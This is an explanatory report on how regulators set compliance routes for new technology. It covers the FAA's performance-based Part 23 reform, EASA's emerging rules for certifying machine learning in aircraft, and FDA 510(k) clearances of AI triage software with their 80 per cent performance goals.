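Detailed design rules work badly for designs that their writers did not foresee. Under the old Part 23, a company with a new technology often needed a special condition (an extra rule written for its product), an exemption, or an official finding that its design was equally safe. All of these took time and paperwork. *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes two FAA-sponsored studies, from 2009 and 2013, that raised concerns that the rules reflected outdated technology and slowed certification of equipment that could improve safety. Congress then ordered a simpler system in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013.

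The FAA expected the new rule to bring safety technology to market sooner, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards* (2016). In *GA welcomes 'pivotal' aircraft-manufacturing reform*, AOPA, an American pilots' association, predicted lower costs for pilots and manufacturers. Part of the reasoning was that a standards committee can revise a technical document faster than a federal agency can amend a regulation. Regulators from other countries also sit on the committee, which should make it easier to use the same evidence abroad.

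The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) made the change. For example, GAO reports that it replaced 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment with one, which requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and to show clearly what they are for.

### The rule on stalls, before and after

An aeroplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, typically because the pilot has let the speed fall too far. One wing may drop before the other, and the aeroplane may start to spin.

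The old rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wings level stall*, prescribed the test as well as the result. The pilot started at least 10 knots above the stall speed and pulled back on the controls so that the aeroplane slowed by no more than one knot per second until it stalled. The manufacturer had to repeat this with the wing flaps and landing gear in each position, and with the engine at idle and at high power. A companion rule covered stalls in a turn. The new objective, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Stall characteristics, stall warning, and spins*, contains no such procedure. The figures are now in the accepted standard, F3180, published by ASTM International, a private standards organisation. The last column of the table includes the changes that the FAA requires in its current list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026).

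| | Old rule | New objective | Accepted standard, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall in straight flight | The pilot can keep roll and yaw within 15° | Controllable, with a clear warning | The pilot can keep roll and change of heading within 20° (below 25,000 feet) |
| Stall in a steady turn | The aeroplane recovers without banking beyond 60° into the turn or 30° the other way | Controllable, with a clear warning | No more than 60° into the turn, and not past level the other way, unless the test pilot judges that the controls can prevent a large overshoot |
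| Who can change the text | The FAA, by amending the regulation | The FAA, by amending the regulation | The ASTM committee, subject to the FAA's acceptance |

So the reform kept detailed tests but moved them to a document that is easier to revise and that a manufacturer may replace with something else. The limit for straight flight is now slightly looser and the limit for turns is tighter. The FAA wrote both new figures itself, as corrections to ASTM's text. The objective also requires that a single-engine aeroplane not certified for aerobatics have no tendency to depart from controlled flight inadvertently, which a bank angle can't fully measure.

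### How a method becomes acceptable

An ASTM committee called F44 writes most of the standards. Its members include manufacturers, industry groups and regulators such as the FAA. To show compliance, an applicant can use a standard that the FAA has accepted or propose its own method. It can also still follow the old detailed rules.

The last option takes more work. Under an FAA advisory circular (2017), the applicant has to justify each departure from an accepted method, much as in aircraft software. The local certification office then decides whether to involve the FAA's specialists, taking into account the safety risk, the applicant's technical ability and anything controversial about the proposal. Difficult points are settled in an issue paper, which formally records a problem in one project and how it was resolved. The FAA describes accepted standards as the quickest path. It doesn't share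 a company's method with others without permission, but it suggests that the company consider offering it to a standards body.

ASTM's policy is to review every standard within five years. Corrections that leave the meaning unchanged take effect automatically, but the FAA has to accept any technical revision. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) announced the first set of 63 means of compliance, based on 30 standards, in May 2018, more than eight months after the new rules took effect. The FAA accepted 46 as ASTM had published them and changed the other 17. The set also had gaps. For example, it did not cover an electric trim system that runs out of control, so the FAA suggested using the old rule for that.

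The FAA accepted no further ASTM standards for 28 months, while ASTM issued four updates. After September 2020 the pace improved, and the FAA accepted newer editions in March 2022, May 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Acceptance is still much faster than in aircraft software, where two decades passed between the FAA's recognition of DO-178B and DO-178C. The FAA also checks the content of the standards. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), it rejected ASTM's tables showing which requirements apply to which aeroplanes because it had found errors in them, and it still rejects many of these tables.

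### A stall standard that stayed at its 2016 edition

The stall standard took longer to develop than the rest. *Flight Test Data Driven Development of Means of Compliance for Low-Speed Flight* (Kish, Wilde and Kimberlin, 2019) describes how ASTM's committee wanted to replace a simple pass or fail with a points system. An aeroplane would first have to pass a series of stall and spin tests. It would then earn points for its stall warning, for resisting a loss of control, and for extra safety features, and would need a minimum score in each category.

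Loss of control in flight accounted for 46 per cent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (broadly, private and other non-airline flying) from 2012 to 2016. European regulators had examined 57 stall and spin accidents and found that 45 happened below 1,000 feet, where a pilot has little or no room to recover. Testing how an aeroplane behaves after it stalls does not address what these pilots need, which is a warning that makes them act sooner. The points system gave manufacturers a reason to install one.

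But the new method was expensive. Depending on the option chosen, Kish and colleagues counted 90 or 114 flight test points for the smaller single-engine aeroplanes and 110 or 190 for larger and multi-engine ones. People in the industry and at the FAA worried about the cost. Some also thought certain tests were unnecessarily dangerous and that the scoring ignored the test pilot's judgement. With FAA funding, Kish and colleagues carried out 39 flights and proposed a compromise, which kept fixed limits for ordinary stalls and awarded points for other behaviour and for better warning systems.

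In 2020 the FAA accepted the 2016 edition of the stall standard instead of the 2019 one. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) still relied on the 2016 edition. In November 2026 the FAA accepted a newer edition, but did not accept the points system as a general route to compliance. It also refused to count devices that slow an aeroplane's descent, such as a whole-aircraft parachute. That seems right given the wording of the objective, because a parachute may save the people on board but does not stop the aeroplane from going out of control.

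Reliance on a 2016 edition until November 2026 is weaker evidence of ossification than the dates suggest, because the FAA and manufacturers had serious doubts about the replacement. A company may also propose parts of the points system for its own aeroplane, but it must then persuade the FAA by itself.

### What GAO found in 2020

GAO studied the reform from September 2019 to November 2020. It read the FAA's documents and interviewed staff at four of the eight certification offices. Those four offices handled 22 of the 29 projects the FAA had identified. GAO also spoke to 13 manufacturers and four associations. Its findings therefore mostly reflect the experiences of people who used the new system in its first three years.

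By July 2020 the FAA had not approved any new aeroplane designs under the new rules, although 11 applications were in progress. It had completed 11 reviews, all for modifications to existing aeroplanes. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about the reform because new designs take years to certify, but the complaints about delay are more informative. One applicant waited two years for the FAA to fully approve its means of compliance, and both companies and FAA staff said that certification could take longer than before. In April 2019 the FAA had moved the person who coordinated its reviews of ASTM standards to other work. It also lacked the budget to send all the relevant experts to ASTM's meetings.

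Paperwork also grew. A single objective might correspond to several standards, or to a few paragraphs in one of them, and no official document showed which, so applicants had to work this out themselves. Staff at one office said an applicant on one project had produced ten times as much documentation as it would have under the old rules. Several other applicants also complained about the work.

Some FAA staff and companies dealt with the uncertainty by checking new proposals against the old rules, in case a proposal had missed something important. This was sensible, but it meant the old rules could keep shaping the evidence after they had stopped being law, because they were the only detailed benchmark everyone knew.

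The reform made some evidence harder for other companies to find. Many businesses modify or repair aeroplanes that someone else designed, and they need to know how the original manufacturer showed its design was safe. They could often infer this from the old regulations, which specified the design. A manufacturer's own means of compliance is confidential, and FAA staff feared that modifiers would struggle to tell how their changes affected it. FAA officials replied that modifiers could propose their own methods, and that means of compliance had always been confidential.

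People on both sides nevertheless supported the reform and expected the early problems to fade. They pointed to electronic cockpit displays, approved since the change, which pilots can install in place of older vacuum-driven instruments. According to the FAA, these displays are less likely to fail and cheaper to maintain. Neither GAO nor the FAA could say whether the reform was working overall. The FAA had no measures of its effect on safety, cost or innovation, and no plan to develop any.

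### The evidence since 2020

The FAA has since acted on all seven of GAO's recommendations, according to GAO's follow-up. In March 2022 it published a table linking each regulation to the relevant standards, and in June it published a guide for staff on reviewing proposed methods. Guidance on when to use an issue paper did not follow until April 2026.

In March 2025 the FAA also gave GAO its first results. The FAA had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aeroplanes under the new rules, and it was approving applications faster. It could not yet judge safety because very few of these aeroplanes were in service.

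These results are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Special conditions and exemptions are for designs that don't fit a detailed rule. Without detailed rules, their number should fall to zero even if new technology is as hard to certify as before, because the disputes would be about the means of compliance instead. The fall in approval times is more encouraging, but GAO gives no figures and no comparison with the old rules, and times would probably have fallen anyway as staff recovered from a slow start. Nine years after the rules took effect, there is reasonable evidence that the FAA has fixed many of the administrative problems, but almost none about whether the aeroplanes are safer.

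### Air taxis and the advantage of going first

Electric air taxis are a harder test of the new Part 23. Most take off vertically, like a helicopter, and then fly on wings, a design the FAA calls powered lift. One company told GAO that the new Part 23 had let it develop its aircraft and pursue certification faster, and that it would otherwise have applied in another country first. The Department of Transportation also credited the reform with speeding up such designs.

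However, the accepted standards were little help to these companies. The FAA's 2020 notice required applicants with vertical take-off designs outside the standards' scope to propose their own means of compliance. In 2022 the FAA decided to certify powered-lift air taxis as a "special class", a category it already used for airships and gliders, which have their own design criteria in place of Part 23. It published criteria for Joby Aviation's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer Aviation's in May 2024, borrowing heavily from the new Part 23. These individual requirements led to general criteria for smaller battery-powered designs, which the FAA set out in advisory circular AC 21.17-4 in July 2025, about 16 months after it published Joby's.

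The methods of proving compliance have spread less easily. AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance* used electric propulsion to illustrate how the reform would work. ASTM would publish a standard, the FAA would accept it, and any company could then follow it. ASTM did publish standards for electric propulsion and the associated electrical systems, in editions dating from 2022 and 2019. But in November 2026 the FAA still did not accept either as a general route, even for ordinary small aeroplanes, so each company had to propose them for its own project and get them approved.

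The first companies to apply probably gained some influence over the general criteria, and they can keep the methods they negotiated to themselves. But they also went through the slowest part of the process, when the FAA was still working out what to ask for. Later applicants can read the criteria before they design anything, and may deal with officials who have seen the same problem before. But they can't see the evidence that satisfied the FAA unless the earlier company shares it, and a company that spent years negotiating a method has little commercial reason to give it to a competitor.

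## Machine learning in aircraft: a route drafted before the methods are settled

Companies that want to put machine learning into an aircraft have less to start from than air taxi makers, who could borrow from the standards for small aeroplanes. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Regulators and industry committees are drafting a compliance route for it while engineers are still working out how to show that such software is safe. If the regulators and committees fix the methods too early, companies may spend years producing the wrong evidence, but waiting leaves each applicant to negotiate its own methods.

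### Why the usual software evidence fails

Many of the proposed systems use a neural network, which turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and there may be millions of them. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors, so nobody chooses individual weights.

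Requirements cannot be fully traced through a neural network. If a network has to find the runway from three miles away, a reviewer can link that requirement to the file of weights, but not to the particular weights that meet it, because the result depends on all of them together. The requirement is also incomplete, since no engineer can write down everything that makes part of an image a runway. The training images have to supply the rest. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of such a model cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

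Code coverage is even less help, because the code that runs a network is mostly a few loops that do the same arithmetic whatever the weights are. Processing a single image may execute every line. A well-trained network and one with random weights could get identical coverage results from the same tests. Even MC/DC adds little, because the code contains hardly any decisions. Following DO-178C can still show that the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the network has learned to recognise runways.

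Assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", according to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning. Goal-based rules aren't enough by themselves either. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds that the specifications in the European small-aeroplane code, which corresponds to the new Part 23, are inadequate for machine learning, so a special condition fills the gap for now.

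### What EASA would ask for instead

EASA's framework has four parts. The developer first analyses what the system is for, how much authority it has and what harm it could do. Learning assurance then covers the data and training. Explainability means giving pilots, investigators and regulators the information they need to understand the system's outputs. Finally, the developer limits whatever risk remains, for example with a separate monitor.

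Learning assurance is the planned work a developer does to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs. It serves much of the purpose that traceability serves for ordinary software.

The developer begins by defining the conditions in which the model should work. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system will operate. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions for which the developer designed the machine-learning part, and it may be narrower than the operational domain. For example, an aircraft may land at night while its camera system works only by day.

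The data must then match the ODD. They must be complete, covering all the conditions in the ODD, including rare ones. They must also be representative, with common and rare conditions appearing in realistic proportions. A data set can have either property without the other. EASA also wants developers to trace where their data came from, check the labels, and keep the training and test data independent.

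After training, the developer needs evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well on new data from the same ODD. A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so the developer measures the gap. The model should also be robust, so that small disturbances, such as blur or a dirty lens, do not cause large errors. The developer then installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and checks that it still behaves the same way. In service, the operator watches for declining performance.

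### A camera that finds the runway

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses for machine learning in aircraft. The details of this example are invented. A camera in the nose takes pictures during the approach, and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each one. Ordinary software works out the aircraft's position from the corners and shows the pilot whether to steer left, right, up or down. The pilot flies the aircraft and can ignore the guidance.

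The firm's top claim is that the aid is safe enough to use on daytime approaches to paved runways, in visibility of at least five kilometres, from three miles out down to 200 feet. It needs four smaller claims to support this:

- The data cover those conditions.
- The network gives seriously wrong guidance on no more than 1 approach in 10,000.
- A monitor catches nearly all of the wrong guidance.
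- Pilots react safely when the monitor removes the guidance.

For the data, the firm might divide the ODD into 4 kinds of light, 5 ranges of visibility, 3 runway surfaces, 6 distances and 5 sideways positions, which makes 1,800 combinations. A million images from 20 sunny airports could leave hundreds of those combinations without a single image. The firm must also keep some airports entirely out of the training data. If it split the images at random, the test would include runways from the training data, and the results would look better than they should.

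For the tests, the firm flies approaches to the airports it held back. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 0.1 per cent of the training images and 0.4 per cent of the new ones. The gap of 0.3 percentage points is evidence of how well the network generalises, but both rates are averages. If all the errors came from wet runways with the sun low ahead, a pilot landing in those conditions would get much worse guidance than the average suggests. The firm therefore has to report results for each part of the operational design domain (ODD).

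### How little testing alone can prove

A perfect test record supports only a limited claim. Suppose the network fails on a proportion p of approaches, and the approaches are independent of one another. The chance of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

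A firm that flies 30,000 independent approaches without a failure can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. To claim a rate of one in a billion, it would need about three billion trials without a failure. The table applies the same rule to the tolerable rates for aircraft systems, counting each flight hour as a trial.

| Tolerable rate per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year | 1,000 aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
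|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 30 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,000 years | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the firm retrains the network to correct the failure, it has, strictly speaking, a new network, and the count of hours starts again.

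The trials must also be independent, and images from the same flight aren't. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 3,600 in a two-minute approach, so a million pictures come from only about 280 approaches, each with one runway in one kind of light. If each approach counts as one trial, a million pictures without an error support an upper bound on the error rate of only about 1 in 93, rather than the 3 in a million that counting each picture would give. A firm can simulate billions of approaches cheaply, but it then has to show that the simulated pictures resemble real ones in every way that affects the network.

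Ordinary aircraft software can't pass such a test either, which is why DO-178 relies on evidence of careful development. Learning assurance takes a similar approach, but it doesn't yet have a record of decades of safe service.

### The monitor

A monitor reduces what the firm has to prove about the network. In this example, the monitor is a small conventional program that the firm can develop under DO-178C. It checks the position from the camera against satellite navigation and the height from a radio altimeter. If the sources disagree by too much, the monitor removes the guidance and alerts the pilot, who can land by eye or climb away and try again. Rushby proposed a similar separate check as a defence against flawed requirements.

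Suppose the network gives seriously wrong guidance on 1 approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, wrong guidance gets past the monitor on

(1 in 10,000) × (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10 million approaches.

By the same 3 ÷ n rule, the firm would need to show that the monitor caught about 3,000 network errors without missing any to support the monitor's figure. At 1 error in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take 30 million approaches, so the firm has to create errors artificially. It is harder to show that the monitor fails independently of the network. If 1 network error in 100 occurs in circumstances that also make the monitor fail, such as a fault in a database that both use, the combined rate is about 1 in a million, ten times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

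For the last claim, which is about people, the firm should test how real crews respond when guidance disappears at 300 feet, because Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would counter MCAS within seconds.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the overarching properties to a harder case, a system at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. The system is a research example, not an approved product, but the paper tests an argument for the kind of system that EASA's first rules are likely to exclude.

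### Three unfinished documents

EASA has got furthest in drafting a compliance route for machine learning in aircraft. It published a roadmap in 2020, a first concept paper with guidance for machine learning in 2021, and a second in March 2024. In November 2025 it turned the guidance into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance with them. EASA took comments until 10 March 2026. It had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

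That proposal is deliberately general. A second proposal will connect the specifications to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but EASA had not issued it as of September. Until EASA completes both steps, a manufacturer can read the draft to learn what evidence the agency will probably want, but can't rely on it as an accepted route.

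The industry standard is also late. SAE International, an American engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee first examined "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It then began drafting a development standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development. Even after publication, the standard won't be an accepted route until regulators recognise it.

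The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024 but has not published detailed specifications. In slides about the roadmap, the FAA (2024) said it would use existing regulations as far as possible and proceed incrementally. It also distinguishes learned AI, whose weights are fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. A fixed system can at least give the same output for the same input, so test results remain valid afterwards. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that the FAA gives no dates for its milestones, while EASA does.

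These delays differ from the one over formal methods, because it is much less clear that a good method for machine learning already exists. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. A standard written in 2019 would probably have established methods that the committee now regards as inadequate. Waiting burdens companies with modest, useful products, which have to agree their evidence case by case.

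### What is in scope and what has to wait

EASA sorts systems by how much they leave to people.

| Level | What the system does | State of the rules in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | In the first proposal |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight | In the first proposal |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Draft guidance only |

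The runway camera is at Level 1. A system that steered the aircraft while the pilot supervised would be at Level 2.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would also initially restrict how critical an AI system's function could be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. A developer can still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change. Under these limits, the first systems don't have to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, which nobody yet has a convincing way to meet with a neural network alone.

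In June 2026 EASA published a draft third concept paper (EASA, 2026) that would extend its guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit facts and rules). EUROCAE says its joint committee with SAE doesn't expect to finish studying what reinforcement learning would require until June 2027. Engineers may be able to use AI tools on the ground with less evidence, because EASA suggests that a tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

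Reports of EASA's longer timetable conflict. Weitering reports that EASA expects teamwork between pilots and AI this decade, while Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. Both give a date of about 2050 for the most autonomous systems.

### Objections from pilots and researchers

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that regulators should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that systems are unsuitable for such settings if nobody can follow their inputs and processing. It also wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board.

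EASA answers part of the objection by pointing to its limits on critical functions and learning in service, and to its requirements for explanations that let a pilot step in. But Level 2 includes automatic decisions, so the disagreement about authority remains. The demand for equal standards is reasonable if it means an equally low risk of accidents, and EASA says AI cannot lower safety expectations. Requiring the same evidence, however, would rule out every neural network, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements one by one.

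*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's guidance for setting high-level objectives but giving developers little help in turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. For the runway camera, a developer has to turn "visibility of at least five kilometres" into a range of contrast in the pictures, then a number of pictures to collect, then a test result. Two competent firms could make those choices differently and produce evidence that a regulator couldn't easily compare.

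EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to measure generalisation, data quality and robustness. EASA describes these topics as central to making AI assurance feasible, which nearly concedes the researchers' point. The acceptable means of compliance should eventually add detail. For now, the vagueness has one advantage, since it lets developers try several methods before EASA settles on one.

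### How aviation law connects to the AI Act

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead changes the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to them.

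The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps this arrangement and adds the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on air operations and aerodromes. The regulation also postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the instruction for aviation has applied since 27 July 2026. EASA's earlier terms of reference mentioned aerodromes only as an example of other areas that its rules might cover.

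"Taken into account" leaves the Commission some freedom. Under the regulation, it is to respect the technical character of aviation and not interfere with existing approval authorities and procedures. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore prove compliance to aviation authorities, under aviation rules. Following the AI Act's harmonised standards gives the manufacturer no presumption of conformity, although the regulation gives makers of AI-enabled machinery that benefit temporarily, until their own sector has standards.

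However, the regulation may help developers collect evidence. A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow tests of aviation AI in real conditions to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. A country must first adopt detailed rules for the tests and notify the Commission, and the tests must still comply with aviation law.

The connection with the AI Act also broadens what evidence should cover in Europe. Waller's presentation links EASA's ethical objectives, which include avoiding unfair bias and loss of human skills, to specific articles of the Act. The FAA says in its slides that it has authority to regulate only safety. Manufacturers using machine learning may therefore need extra evidence for Europe, even if the two authorities agree completely on how to test the network.

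## Medical devices in the United States: comparison with older products and pre-agreed changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell AI in medical devices for years, while aviation regulators are still drafting their first rules for neural networks. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 950 of these devices in November 2024. Nearly all had come through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company compares its device with one already on the market instead of proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. Companies therefore tend to model the evidence for a new device on the evidence for an older one.

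### How the comparison works

The older device is called the predicate, and the company must show that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, that technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company needs data showing that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A company with a new type of device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it can apply through the De Novo procedure. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category with binding requirements called special controls, and later companies can use the device as a predicate.

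A company can settle part of the comparison by declaring that its device conforms to a consensus standard the FDA recognises. The FDA then usually needs less of the underlying test data. This works best for technology engineers already understand well. The first program for flagging urgent scans cited one recognised standard, DICOM, which covers the storage and exchange of medical images. Conformity with DICOM is evidence that the program can read a hospital's image files, but not that it can detect a blocked artery.

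Programs of this kind analyse each new scan and alert a doctor if it shows signs of a possible emergency. They don't make a diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The first was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain. The FDA authorised it through De Novo in February 2018 and later added the new category to its regulations (Federal Register, 2020).

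The special controls require test results that demonstrate "effective triage", using an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness, such as how much sooner the chosen clinicians review an urgent image. The tests must also include enough cases from important patient groups and equipment types to estimate performance for each. The controls don't set a pass mark. Innolitics, a consulting firm that reposts FDA files, has the full decision.

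### From one program to the next

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that a program flags, and specificity is the share of scans without it that the program does not flag. The table covers several programs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Program and date | Predicate | Looks for | Scans | Sensitivity, % | Specificity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, February 2018 | None | Blocked brain artery | 300 | 87.8 (81.2–92.5) | 89.6 (83.7–93.9) |
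| BriefCase, August 2018 | ContaCT | Bleeding in the brain | 198 | 93.6 (86.6–97.6) | 92.3 (85.4–96.6) |
| Viz ICH, March 2020 | ContaCT and BriefCase | Bleeding in the brain | 261 | 93 (87–97) | 90 (84–94) |
| InferRead, August 2021 | BriefCase | Bleeding in the brain | 369 | 91.6 (86.7–95.1) | 92.2 (87.2–95.7) |
| Scaida, November 2025 | InferRead | Bleeding in the brain | 294 | 86.7 (81.1–90.8) | 88.7 (81.2–93.4) |
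| BriefCase-Triage, January 2026 | Earlier version | Brain aneurysm | 544 | 87.8 (83.1–91.6) | 91.6 (87.9–94.5) |

ContaCT and BriefCase look for different conditions on different types of scan. In its summary, as copied by Innolitics, BriefCase's maker, Aidoc, called the difference in use slight and argued that both programs raised the same safety questions. A year after authorizing ContaCT, the FDA accepted it as the predicate for cmTriage, CureMetrix's program for flagging suspicious mammograms, although minutes rarely matter in breast screening as they do in a stroke. In the comparison that FDA (2019) published with its decision, CureMetrix noted that the programs examine different parts of the body and concluded that the differences raise no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

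A chain of comparisons can also let performance decline from one product to the next. BriefCase missed 6.4 per cent of the scans with bleeding, InferRead 8.4 per cent and Scaida 13.3 per cent. The share roughly doubled in two steps, yet each company could call its program equivalent to the one before. The samples were small and the patients different, so chance or harder scans could explain the increase. But the summary from Scaida's maker, mlHealth 360, released by FDA (2025), reports no test of Scaida and InferRead on the same scans, so readers can't tell whether Scaida performs worse.

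### An 80 per cent goal without a published reason

The performance goal limits this drift. Aidoc set a goal of 80 per cent for both sensitivity and specificity in 2018. Viz.ai used the same goal for its own bleeding detector in 2020, and Infervision, the maker of InferRead, used it in 2021, according to Innolitics' page on InferRead. Shanghai United Imaging used it in 2024 for a program tested on 295 scans, according to Innolitics' *uAI Easy Triage ICH*. Aidoc used it again when it extended BriefCase to blood clots in the lungs, and still used it for aneurysms in 2026. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) counted eight cleared programs for lung clots, all with reported sensitivity and specificity above 80 per cent.

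It is unclear who chose the 80 per cent goal. The FDA blacked out the numerical goals in its public decision on ContaCT. The lower ends of ContaCT's confidence intervals, 81.2 and 83.7 per cent, are consistent with a goal of 80 per cent but don't prove that this was the goal. Aidoc stated the 80 per cent goal openly six months later and gave no clinical reason for it. Companies most likely copied a goal the FDA had already accepted. If so, the goal works much like an officially accepted compliance route, although it comes from precedent and not from the regulation.

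CureMetrix did explain its targets, which it based on results from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network that measures how well American radiologists read mammograms. The lower ends of the consortium's ranges were 80.7 per cent for sensitivity and 82.6 per cent for specificity. On 1,255 mammograms, cmTriage reached 86.9 and 88.5 per cent, and the lower bounds of both confidence intervals were above the consortium's figures. CureMetrix's targets were also close to 80 per cent, but readers can see what they were based on and argue for higher ones if radiologists improve.

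The FDA can also publish a performance threshold. Its *Product Classification* entry for the category that includes cmTriage links effective triage to an area under the curve (AUC) above 95 per cent. The AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the condition than to a randomly chosen scan without it. cmTriage's AUC was 95.1 per cent.

### What a company needs from 200 positive scans

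A program has to score well above 80 per cent to meet the goal. In its 2020 summary, reposted by Innolitics, Viz.ai said it met the goal because the lower end of each 95 per cent confidence interval was above 80 per cent.

Suppose a company tests its program on 200 scans that show bleeding. If the program's true sensitivity were exactly 80 per cent, it would flag 160 of them on average, with a standard deviation of

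√(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.7 scans.

The company needs a result so high that such a program would reach it no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. In symbols, it needs the smallest x for which

P(X ≥ x) ≤ 0.025, where X is binomial with n = 200 and p = 0.8.

To pass, the program must detect bleeding in at least 172 of the 200 scans from patients who have it, or 86 per cent, so it can miss up to 28. The 95 per cent interval then runs from about 80.4 to 90.5 per cent. With 171 the company would fail, because a program with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would do that well almost 3 per cent of the time, which is above the 2.5 per cent limit that the interval sets.

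The required score depends on the size of the test. A company with 50 positive scans needs 46 correct answers (92 per cent), and one with 100 needs 89. With 1,000, about 82.5 per cent is enough. The required score falls because a larger test leaves less doubt that the true figure is above 80 per cent. This helps to explain why companies don't use very small tests. A program with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent would pass about 70 per cent of the time with 100 positive scans, but about 97 per cent of the time with 200. Beyond that, a larger test does little to improve a good program's chance of clearance, even though it would reveal more about the patients the program fails.

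### What the scores leave out

As with the runway camera, a good average can hide poor results in particular cases. In Scaida's test, epidural haemorrhages, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, made up 7.4 per cent of the bleeding. If each patient had only one type, that is about 14 scans. Even if Scaida had flagged all 14, the lower end of the interval would have been

0.025^(1/14) ≈ 77 per cent,

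which is below the goal. The company gave no separate results for each type in its summary.

The test sets also contain a much higher share of positive scans than a hospital usually sees. In most of these tests about half the scans were positive, and in Scaida's it was 64 per cent. Aidoc's 2026 summary, also on Innolitics, estimates that 47.6 per cent of alerts would be correct in practice, which implies that about 8 per cent of patients have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 such patients, the program would correctly flag about 70 of the 80 with an aneurysm and wrongly flag 77 of the other 920. A program with exactly 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity would flag 64 correctly and 184 wrongly, so about three alerts in four would be false. A doctor who gets that many false alerts may start to ignore the alerts.

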